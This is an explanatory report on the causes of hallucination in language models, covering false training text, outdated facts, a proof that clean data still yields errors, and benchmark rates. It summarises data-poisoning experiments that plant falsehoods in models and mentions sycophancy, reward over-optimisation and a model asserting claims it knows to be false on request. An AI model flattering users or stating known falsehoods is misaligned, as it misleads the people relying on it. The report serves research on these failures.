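# Broad causes of hallucination in language models: training-data noise, distributional shift, over-optimised human feedback and sycophancy

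## What a hallucination is and what would show that something causes it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. These models sometimes produce false statements in the same confident tone as true ones, and researchers call such an output a hallucination. People often attribute hallucinations to one of four broad causes: errors in the text the model learned from (training-data noise), inputs unlike that text (distributional shift), too much training to score well on a model of human approval (over-optimisation), and a tendency to agree with the user (sycophancy).

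Definitions of hallucination differ only slightly. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as text that is fluent and grammatical but "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition that stresses plausibility. A workable definition is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or that its source does not support. This excludes garbled text, which is not plausible, and hedged answers such as "Possibly 1912, but I am not sure", even if the year is wrong. It also excludes a short story that the user asked for, because the story is not presented as fact. The word is a little unfortunate, since in psychology a hallucination is a false perception, and a model that answers a question from memory is not perceiving anything.

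### Contradicting the prompt and contradicting the world

A language model can hallucinate by contradicting its input or by contradicting the world. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) illustrates the first with a summary that says Einstein was born in Berlin when the user's article says Ulm. It illustrates the second with a model that, given no document, calls Toronto the capital of Canada. Surveys call the first kind a failure of faithfulness and the second a failure of factuality.

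A summary can be faithful to its source and still be false. If the article wrongly said Berlin, a faithful summary would repeat the error, and a summary that silently corrected it to Ulm would be true but unfaithful. A model is also unfaithful, though less seriously, when it adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The literature calls such additions extrinsic, and they may well be true. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which the reference text doesn't mention.

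False text in the training data could plausibly explain why a model says Toronto, but it is a less likely explanation when the model says Berlin, because the prompt contained the right answer.

### Three routes to a false answer

Factual errors divide further by what the network had learned. Sometimes it never learned the fact. For example, one benchmark question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The answer is 24.8, but a model may reply 28.0 if the figure appeared too rarely in its training data for it to retain, or never appeared at all. In the extreme case, there is no fact to learn. Gao and colleagues asked models who manufactures "volor pri octacap", a medicine that does not exist, so any company name in reply is a fabrication.

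In other cases the network learned a falsehood. If the false claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains appears often in a model's training text, the model may repeat it, and so reproduce its data quite accurately.

Finally, a model may know a fact but state something else. "Know" here usually means that the model gives the right answer when asked in another way, or that researchers can read the right answer off its internal activity. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false, when it judges the harm to be low.

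More text about coke would help a model give the correct heating value, and cleaner text would help it avoid repeating the brain myth. Neither would help a model that has already learned the right answer but doesn't give it. A false answer alone doesn't show what caused it. The answer "28.0", for example, could be a guess or could come from a misprinted table. A count of false answers therefore isn't evidence for any particular cause until someone has found out what the model had learned.

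### The training stages, and where each cause is supposed to enter

Developers build a model in stages, beginning with *pretraining*. The network processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters to make each actual next token more probable. Its probability for a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

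P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*yₘ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₘ*₋₁)

This objective does not depend on whether a sentence is true, so training makes false sentences in the corpus more probable in the same way as true ones. This is how training-data noise affects the model. Training on this objective produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to answer questions.

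Anh-Hoang and colleagues use the same notation to define hallucination as occurring when P(*y* false | *x*) exceeds P(*y* true | *x*). This is a useful description but explains little, because ignorance and a learned falsehood can both produce the inequality. A model can also hallucinate when the inequality does not hold. If it gives Ottawa 60 per cent and Toronto 40 per cent, and the software samples in those proportions, the user will read "Toronto" four times in ten.

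Developers next use *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) to train the base model further on example prompts paired with the responses they want. Distributional shift can arise at two points. One is SFT, because the examples may call for facts that the base model never learned. The other is ordinary use, when someone types a prompt unlike anything in training.

*Preference training* follows, most often as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which response they would prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the score only approximates quality, over-optimisation can occur, where the score keeps rising while quality falls. Sycophancy is thought to enter at the same stage, because if people tend to prefer responses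 that agree with them, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly. The base model may already lean towards agreement, which has to be tested separately.

The newest stage is *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, and rewards success. Developers use this method to teach models to reason at length before they reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn through it to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. None of the four causes usually arises at this stage, but a related worry is that guessing becomes the better policy when the checker gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know".

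The four causes are of different kinds. Noise is a property of text, shift is a relation between two bodies of text, over-optimisation happens during training, and sycophancy is a behaviour. So two of them can both help explain the same false answer, and sycophancy may itself result from over-optimisation.

### Calibration, abstention and current rates

A model is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the answers it gives a 70 per cent probability are right, and likewise for other probabilities. A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. It may correctly give its best guess a 40 per cent chance of being right and then state that guess without qualification. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" roughly like this in Claude Opus 5, which confidently stated answers it was unsure of.

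What such a model could do instead is abstain, that is, decline to answer. Abstention complicates every published hallucination rate, and the benchmark most often quoted below shows how. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, put difficult factual questions to models without web search or other tools, and told them to answer only if confident. A grading model then sorted the answers into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). Three measures follow:

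- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a false answer instead of abstaining. Readers easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are false. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 was right on 39 per cent of questions and had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, so it gave false answers to about 49 questions in every 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, was right on only 16 per cent, but its hallucination rate was 26 per cent, so it gave false answers to only about 22 in every 100. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Claude Fable 5 (67.2 against 65.4 per cent) but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6 against 63.6 per cent), which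 left their net scores level.

The leading models of late 2026 still hallucinate often when answering hard questions from memory, though much less than a year earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, ranks first of 74 models for general capability on Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. It also leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79 per cent correct and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 false answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate, the share of missed questions that it answered falsely rather than declined, is therefore somewhat over half. The lowest rate on that test is 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. A model can also reach a low rate by declining often, and the small LFM3-1.7B comes next with 8 per cent. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6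 Astra, against 92 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best net score of any model in November 2025 was 4.8, and the newer version has dropped questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 67 probably understates the progress. For Astra, OpenAI instead measures the share of responses with any factual error in conversations that users had flagged for errors. An abstention presumably counts as a response without an error, and OpenAI warns that the rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. Small differences between any of these numbers mean little. After OpenAI changed some of Astra's launch figures, a spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026).

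### Black boxes and neurons

Gao and colleagues group earlier explanations of hallucination under *data*, *objectives* and *decoding*. The data explanations are uneven coverage and bias, which make rarely mentioned facts hard to recall. The objectives explanation is that training rewards confident prediction and does little to encourage a model to express uncertainty. Decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, adds randomness, and an early error can grow because each token becomes part of the context for the next. The four causes in this report only partly fit this scheme. Noise belongs under data, and over-optimisation and sycophancy belong mostly under objectives, but distributional shift concerns the match between data and use, and none of the four causes is about decoding.

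All these explanations are macroscopic, meaning that they relate a network's inputs (text, rewards, prompts) to its outputs and treat the network itself as a black box. The finding that smoking raises the rate of lung cancer is macroscopic in the same sense. It can be true, well supported and very useful without showing what happened in a particular patient's cells. Gao and colleagues are right to say only that current studies "largely" take this view, since they also cite work that detects hallucinations from a network's internal states.

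Their own unit of analysis is the neuron. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which takes the list of numbers that represents the current token, computes many intermediate values from it, and combines them to update the list. Each unit that computes an intermediate value is called a neuron, and the value is its activation. Researchers can record an activation or overwrite it and observe what the model does next.

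### What each kind of evidence can establish

Something causes hallucination if changing it, with everything else fixed, would change how often the model hallucinates. Correlation is the easiest evidence to gather and the weakest. Suppose models make the most errors on topics where web text is full of mistakes. Those topics may also be obscure, and obscurity alone could explain the errors.

The attribution framework of Anh-Hoang and colleagues shows how hard it is to identify a cause. They measure "prompt sensitivity", the average deviation in one model's hallucination rate as the prompt style changes, and "model variability", the average deviation across models when the prompt stays the same. Measuring prompt sensitivity is a controlled experiment, since only the prompt changes. Model variability doesn't isolate a cause, because models differ in data, size and tuning all at once. A large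 value shows that something about the models matters, but not what. They also draw the line between "high" and "low" at the median of the models they tested, so about half count as high however small the deviations are.

A *controlled intervention* removes most of this ambiguity. Researchers train two copies of a model that differ in one respect, such as the share of false statements in the data, and compare how often each hallucinates. If the rates differ by more than chance would produce, that one change caused the difference. Because repeating the pretraining of a leading model is very expensive, these experiments tend to use small models or alter only a late stage of training, and they may add more noise than any real corpus contains. They therefore show that a factor can produce hallucinations, but not what share of hallucinations it produces in a deployed model. Gao and colleagues apply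 the same logic inside the network. They first use certain neurons to predict hallucinations, then scale those neurons' activations up and down.

*Comparing checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training, can show when a behaviour appeared. Researchers can put the same questions to the base model, the fine-tuned model and the final one. If the base model already shows the behaviour, preference training did not create it, although it may have strengthened it. If the behaviour appears only later, it is less certain that the later stage created it. Each stage changes many things at once, and a base model that only continues text may already have had a tendency that question-and-answer tests could not reveal.

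A *proof* can show that any model trained in a certain way must err at some minimum rate, even on perfectly clean data, which no experiment could establish for every model. The conclusion holds only where the proof's assumptions do. The minimum may also be well below the observed rate, in which case most of the errors still need another explanation. And a proof about errors applies to hallucinations only if the model has to answer, since a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate.

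## False and contradictory text in the training data

Training-data noise is false, contradictory, outdated or mismatched content in the text a model learns from. Useless text also counts as noise, even if every word of it is accurate, because it can lead to false answers too. That makes five kinds:

- false statements, such as the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains
- contradictions, where one document gives a birth year as 1912 and another gives 1921
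- outdated facts, which were correct when someone wrote them down
- mismatched pairs, where a training example joins a source to a summary or translation that doesn't correspond to it
- low-value text, such as the serial numbers of random products, which crowds out facts that people ask about

### Copied misconceptions

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its corpus. Suppose that 100 documents contain the words "humans use", and that 70 continue with "ten per cent of their brains" and 30 with "all of their brains". If *q* is the share of documents with the myth and *p* is the probability the model gives it, the average training loss is

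−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

which is lowest when *p* = *q*, here 0.7. Sampling will then produce the myth about seven times in ten, and software that always picks the likeliest continuation will output it every time, which is worse than the corpus itself. Real models generalise across wordings, so nobody can read the probability off a simple count, but a common falsehood still tends to become a likely answer.

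*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such answers imitative falsehoods and uses 817 questions to elicit them, on topics from health and law to conspiracies. The best model tested, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. With an ordinary prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 were less truthful, and the share of truthful answers fell from 37 per cent at 350 million parameters to 20 per cent at 175 billion. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

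Copying would explain this decline, because a larger model fits its corpus more closely. The choice of questions could also explain it, since Lin and colleagues discarded those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which would lower that model's score whether or not it was copying. But GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that was not used in the filtering, showed a similar decline. Larger models also did better when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Copying is therefore a convincing explanation of the overall pattern, but not of every false answer. When asked what percentage of the brain a person typically uses, GPT-J answered about 20 per cent, which is false but isn't the usual myth.

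Unlike TruthfulQA, *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) varied the training data. It used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu further trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text, and repeated each condition three times. The 100 passages made up 1.76 per cent of this extra training text. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

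Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after the neutral text. The count varied widely between training runs (5, 2 and 8 answers out of 12), so the exact total is unreliable, but neither control produced more than one such answer in any run. The models also still asserted the arrests when they no longer gave the number 183. In a further experiment, models trained on the misleading wording made the claim even when the training text gave the correct count of 24, so a data filter that checked only figures would have missed the misleading text.

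Frequency in the corpus is only part of the explanation. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo3, an open model. Their prompts gave obviously true and obviously false claims as examples, followed by a common misconception or a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance rose and fell between checkpoints instead of improving steadily, even though every checkpoint had learned from the same randomly shuffled mixture. So a model trained on one corpus can judge claims by whether they are true at one checkpoint and by whether they sound true a little later. Wen and colleagues suggest that the swings depend on the particular documents in each stretch of training, but this is still a conjecture.

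### How much false text it takes

A percentage of false text can be misread, because it may refer to the whole corpus or only to the text about one fact. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured the share per fact. They paired 52 well-established facts with plausible falsehoods (Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France), wrote both versions in many styles, and further trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters only on these texts.

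| False share of the text about these facts | Answers giving the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The rate of false answers rose roughly in proportion to the share of false text, as one would expect if the models were mostly matching how often each version appeared in training. (According to the abstract, "moderate" poisoning of 50 to 100 per cent flips over 55 per cent of answers, but that figure fits only the top of the range.) Answers that matched neither version stayed at around 25 to 35 per cent throughout, so the models mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones and did not become more hesitant.

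A much smaller amount of false text can matter when it is measured as a share of the whole corpus. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 per cent of a training dataset with medical misinformation. Harmful completions rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.001 per cent is ten million tokens, which could be a large share of the text on a narrow subject. Like other experiments with planted errors, this one is evidence about the effect of a given amount of false text, not about how often ordinary errors on the web cause hallucinations. The experimenters also used adversarial prompts and counted harmful completions, which are not the same as false ones.

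The size of the effect also depends on how researchers question the model. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country of the form "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matched controls on true versions. When asked to choose between the true and false capitals, the models chose the false one 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. In a second test, the models answered a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule converted their answers into a choice from eight options. They picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did.

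Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in this game was 26.4 points below its control. The planted answer accounted for only 10.3 of those points, and other errors accounted for the rest. Counting only copied falsehoods can therefore miss much of the harm, although asking about a falsehood directly can exaggerate how firmly the model has learned it. Models would be very unlikely to call Berlin the capital of France without this training, which is some evidence against the claim that data only amplify errors.

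After training on false statements, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower on general knowledge than the original model, but only 0.31 points lower than a copy trained on true statements. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the additional training itself. Comparing the model only with the original would have led to the wrong conclusion that the false statements caused the loss.

### When documents disagree

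If half the documents about someone give 1912 as the birth year and half give 1921, a model that matches frequencies will give each year a probability of about 0.5. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch to test whether training favours the truth when the counts are equal. Each mathematics problem in the training data appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in some corpora and all followed one consistent false rule in others.

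Measuring a preference for truth is harder here than it looks. The usual method compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. But if a model gives the truth 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 over *N* possible errors, each error gets only 0.5/*N*, and the truth wins the comparison without any preference for it. Krestnikov instead added up all the errors that the generator could have produced:

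share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50 per cent on this measure. Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent, whereas the usual comparison gave 87.4 per cent. This model therefore showed a modest preference for the truth, and smaller models trained on the same corpus showed none. Against the consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8 per cent, and models of up to 3 billion parameters stayed at about 50 per cent. The preference then depended on how frequent the false solutions were. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of cases, and when 80 per cent followed it, this rose to 90 per cent of cases.

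This suggests that scattered misprints partly cancel out, unlike a misconception that people repeat in much the same form everywhere. The conclusion is tentative because the models were tiny and the main evidence is from mathematics. Krestnikov also reports one case in which the models favoured the truth over a consistent false rule, and the reason is not settled.

A model may learn contradictory claims separately instead of averaging them. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that models learn to represent truth because true sentences tend to appear near other true sentences, and false ones near other false ones. Distinguishing the two kinds of document would then help a model predict the next word. In Llama 3 8B, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activations separated true statements from false ones with over 95 per cent accuracy,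 and placing false sentences before a prompt affected the model's predictions. The same network may therefore have learned both 1912 and 1921, with the surrounding text helping to determine which it gives.

### Facts that were true when written

A model that learns a statement without its date can repeat it after it has become false. In 2011, a review of medical trials concluded that it was not yet clear whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, an update had concluded that they may help a little. Both conclusions remain in the training data, and other pages have had more time to repeat the older one.

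For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which reviews had changed their verdict, and asked eight models to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The models gave the outdated label 32 to 41 per cent of the time. Vladika and colleagues interpret this as consistent reliance on old knowledge, but random guessing among three labels would produce the outdated one about a third of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were somewhat above that level, at about 40 per cent, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 were slightly below it. The researchers' search of OLMo's training corpus is better evidence of why a model might give outdated answers. They found the titles of older reviews there more often than those of newer ones, so a model that follows frequency would lean towards the older verdict.

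*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) provides similar evidence by estimating the year that base models associate with "now". For two OLMo 2 models, the estimate was 2022 or earlier after the first stage of pretraining and 2023 or later after the second. Simple counts from the training data shifted in the same way.

The 2011 review contained no error, so it is a little odd to call it noise. If the training data also include the newer fact, the two statements contradict each other, and better dating or weighting of the documents could help. If the world changed after the developers collected the data, cleaning the data would not have helped, and the problem is a distributional shift between training and use. Most of the medical questions belong with the contradictions, because nearly all the newer verdicts came out before 2023, when the models' training data end.

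### Sources and targets that do not match

A model learns to add unsupported details when the source and target in its training pairs don't match. Suppose a table gives a person's name and birthplace, and the target sentence also gives a nationality. The model can make that target more probable only by guessing the nationality, perhaps from the name. After many such examples, it will supply a nationality whether or not the table has one. WikiBio, an older dataset that pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with the opening sentences of the articles, contains such mismatches. A similar problem arose in translation when automatic tools paired sentences from the web with translations of something else. The resulting hallucinations are unfaithful to the source, and they can arise even if every sentence in the training set is true.

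### Low-value text and source labels

Low-value text in the training data keeps a model from learning some facts, so the model may have to guess when asked for someone's birth date or the heating value of coke.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this crowding out by training models on invented biographies, which let them calculate how many bits of fact a model had stored. When a model saw each fact 100 times and no other text, it could store about one bit per parameter. They then added text about 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them, until it made up seven-eighths of the training data. The models still saw each of the original facts 100 times, so training took eight times as long, but their capacity for those facts fell by a factor of up to 20.

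The loss shrank with more repetition, to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000, so rare facts suffer most. When the other seven-eighths of the text described the same 1,000 people over and over, the models lost nothing. The damage therefore came from low-value text that was too varied to learn, not from the amount of it. None of this text was false in the way the bushfire posts were, and the experiment measured how much the models stored, not whether they gave false answers.

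Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting one special token at the start of every useful biography cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and eliminated it at 300 exposures. The models learned from the data, without being told, that text after the token was worth storing. In practice, a developer could start each document with its domain name, such as wikipedia.org.

Ordinary pretraining leaves such labels out. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge the reliability of what they read, argues that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Adding labels has had mixed results. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports consistent gains from putting web addresses before real documents, in models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Scrambled addresses also helped, which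 suggests that the benefit comes mainly from grouping documents by source. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found that labels helped on tasks with long prompts but not short ones. A model trained with labels seems to get worse at inferring the kind of text from a few words. Factual questions are usually short, so labels may help less with them than the biographies suggest.

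Labels also help when a model correctly reports what a false source claims. If a user asks what the Facebook posts alleged and the model answers that they alleged 183 arrests for arson, the answer is true, and the model could give it from memory only because it had learned from the false posts or from text about them. If the model drops the attribution and states the arrests as fact, it is hallucinating. Deleting every false document would prevent this, but the model would then be unable to describe or correct a rumour. Developers might do better to follow Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, in which the corrected posts kept the topic and changed the claim.

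### What later training removes

One objection is that people use models that developers have trained further, not base models, and famous misconceptions are easy to train against because so many lists of them exist. Lin and colleagues offer some support for this. By early 2022, models with extra training for honesty or from human preferences did clearly better on their questions than the original GPT-3, and at the largest sizes truthfulness was rising with scale again. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's early model, which followed this pattern when it was trained to answer as if prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that training, it became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had. The best of these models, which could search the web, still scored well below humans.

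Some of the improvement may come from abstention. The prompt that raised GPT-3's share of truthful answers from 20 to 58 per cent raised the share that were both true and informative only from 18 to 21 per cent. GPT-3 had mostly begun to give non-committal replies, which the benchmark counts as truthful.

Later training is also likely to work best on known falsehoods. It will do less about consistent errors on obscure subjects, which aren't on any list of myths and which, on Krestnikov's evidence, pretraining doesn't reliably filter out either. Even when an error is known, training can fail to correct it fully. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their poisoned models on the true facts, the models again answered direct questions correctly, but the decisions that depended on those facts did not recover.

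Correcting outdated facts requires newer information, which will also go out of date. Other facts are missing from the model because low-value text crowded them out. Training a model to be honest can teach it to decline to answer, but can't supply a fact it never stored, such as a birth date. Many of the hard questions on which current models still hallucinate ask for obscure details like this, about which there is no popular myth to copy. Cleaner data would help with some of these questions by making room for more facts, but there is a proof that training on error-free data still produces some errors.

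## Errors that clean data also produce

A corpus without false sentences can still leave out a retired teacher's birthday. A base model trained on that corpus will still continue "Her birthday is" with a date, because a date usually follows those words. Cleaning the data would not have prevented the error, because the cause is a missing fact.

Asking a model the same question several times is a rough way to tell whether it is guessing or copying an error from its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model copying a misprint would probably have repeated one date.

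Kalai and his co-authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, also proved that ordinary pretraining leads to errors like this one. A revised version of the proof appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### From judging statements to producing them

The proof relates producing valid statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used to judge validity, at least roughly, by accepting statements to which it assigns a probability above some threshold and rejecting the rest. The theorem shows that a model that sorts statements badly in this way must also produce falsehoods.

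Take a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones (*V*) and false ones (*E*), and suppose the training text comes from a distribution that contains only valid ones. The sorting test draws half its items from that distribution and picks the other half evenly from *E*. The threshold is 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false statements. Then for any model

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

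- err is the probability that the model produces a false statement.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test items it sorts wrongly (the subscript stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*| / |*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is usually small.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total that the training distribution gives them.

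The factor of 2 comes from considering the two possible sorting mistakes, the first of which is accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model accepts one only if it produces that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ.

The other mistake is to reject a valid statement. Suppose the rejected valid statements make up a share *r* of the training distribution, and therefore *r*/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model produces rejected statements with probability at least *r* − δ. Rejected statements that are valid have a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because there are only |*V*| valid statements and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. At least *r* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output is therefore false, and adding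 the two cases gives the theorem.

For the teacher's birthday, one date is valid and 364 are false. A model with no information about her gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It classifies every false date correctly and the true one incorrectly, so errᵢᵢᵥ is one half. Because it accepts no dates, δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 363/364, just below the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

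A model can sort badly because it lacks facts or because it is unsuited to the task. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". Given one prompt beginning "She lost it" and another beginning "He lost it", it will be wrong at least half the time, however clean its data. Kalai and colleagues suspect a similar problem with letter counting, since language models process tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

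### Facts that appear exactly once

The best-known result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. In the formal version, each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list of options and independently of the others. Each training example pairs a question with its right answer or with "I don't know", which also counts as valid.

The training data contain no information about the answers to questions they never answer, so those answers might as well be picked after training. By then the model has already fixed which answers it would accept, so it sorts right answers from wrong ones on these questions no better than a coin toss, with an error rate of one half. Apart from the correction terms, the model's error rate when it generates answers is at least twice its sorting error rate. It is therefore at least the probability that the next answered question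 drawn from the same source is one the training data never answered, again apart from those terms.

Nobody can observe this probability directly, but a method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates it by the share of training examples that appear exactly once, known as singletons. The reasoning is simple. If you take one example out of the corpus at random, it will be new to the remaining corpus only if it was a singleton. The singleton share therefore indicates how often the next example will be new. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

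err ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the number of questions answered exactly once divided by *N*, and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

If *s* is 0.20 and each person has 364 wrong birthdays, the second term is about 0.005. With a million examples, the third term is 0.118, and the minimum error rate is about 0.08 before subtracting δ. With a hundred million examples, the third term falls to 0.015 and the minimum rises to about 0.18, again before subtracting δ. With only 100,000 examples, the result is negative, so it sets no useful minimum. The popular claim that a base model will hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays if 20 per cent appear once is therefore an approximation for very large corpora. Kalai and colleagues use the 20 per cent figure as an illustration, not a measurement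 of any real corpus.

The constants are the same in the preprint and in *Nature*. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* derives the third term as 6 ln(3*N*/γ)/√*N*, where γ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. When γ is 0.01, the numerator is 6 ln 300 + 6 ln *N*, and 6 ln 300 is about 34.2, which the paper rounds up to 35.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gave an earlier version of the result, which covered neither prompts nor abstentions. In its simplest form, the earlier bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations from the singleton share. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, so with a singleton share of 0.20 the bound would be negative and therefore uninformative. The newer bound subtracts only 2/364.

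The singletons indicate how many other facts are missing from the training data, and are not necessarily the facts the model gets wrong. To show that the bound is nearly tight, the supplement describes a model that memorises every answer it has seen even once and guesses uniformly at random on the rest. With a hundred million examples and the same singleton share, its error rate would be at most about 0.20. Real networks do worse on rare facts because they usually need to see a fact many times before they store it, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies showed.

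This ideal memoriser also outputs "I don't know" on unseen questions as often as the training text does, and guesses the rest of the time. Its abstentions match how often people decline to answer, but are unrelated to what it has memorised. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the corpus would make it guess less often, but it still wouldn't learn which facts it lacks.

### How well the premises hold

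*Calibration* in this theorem is weaker than the usual condition, requiring only that the model and the training text give the same total probability to the statements above the threshold. Pretraining tends to produce this. If the model's total were too high or too low, multiplying all those probabilities by one factor and rescaling would reduce the training loss, so a network flexible enough to make that adjustment will end up with δ near zero. Calibration is therefore a fairly safe assumption for base models, but less so after further training. GPT-4, for example, was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before.

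Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that bad calibration alone does not keep a model from hallucinating. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, where all the training data are true, a model can hallucinate only if it innovates. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that a larger corpus does not remove the problem if the model keeps innovating. Their result relies on the strong assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

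The result assumes error-free data, so the minimum applies even in the best case. Kalai and colleagues expect noisy data to produce more errors still. They don't prove this, but it is plausible given what happened to the models trained on false bushfire posts.

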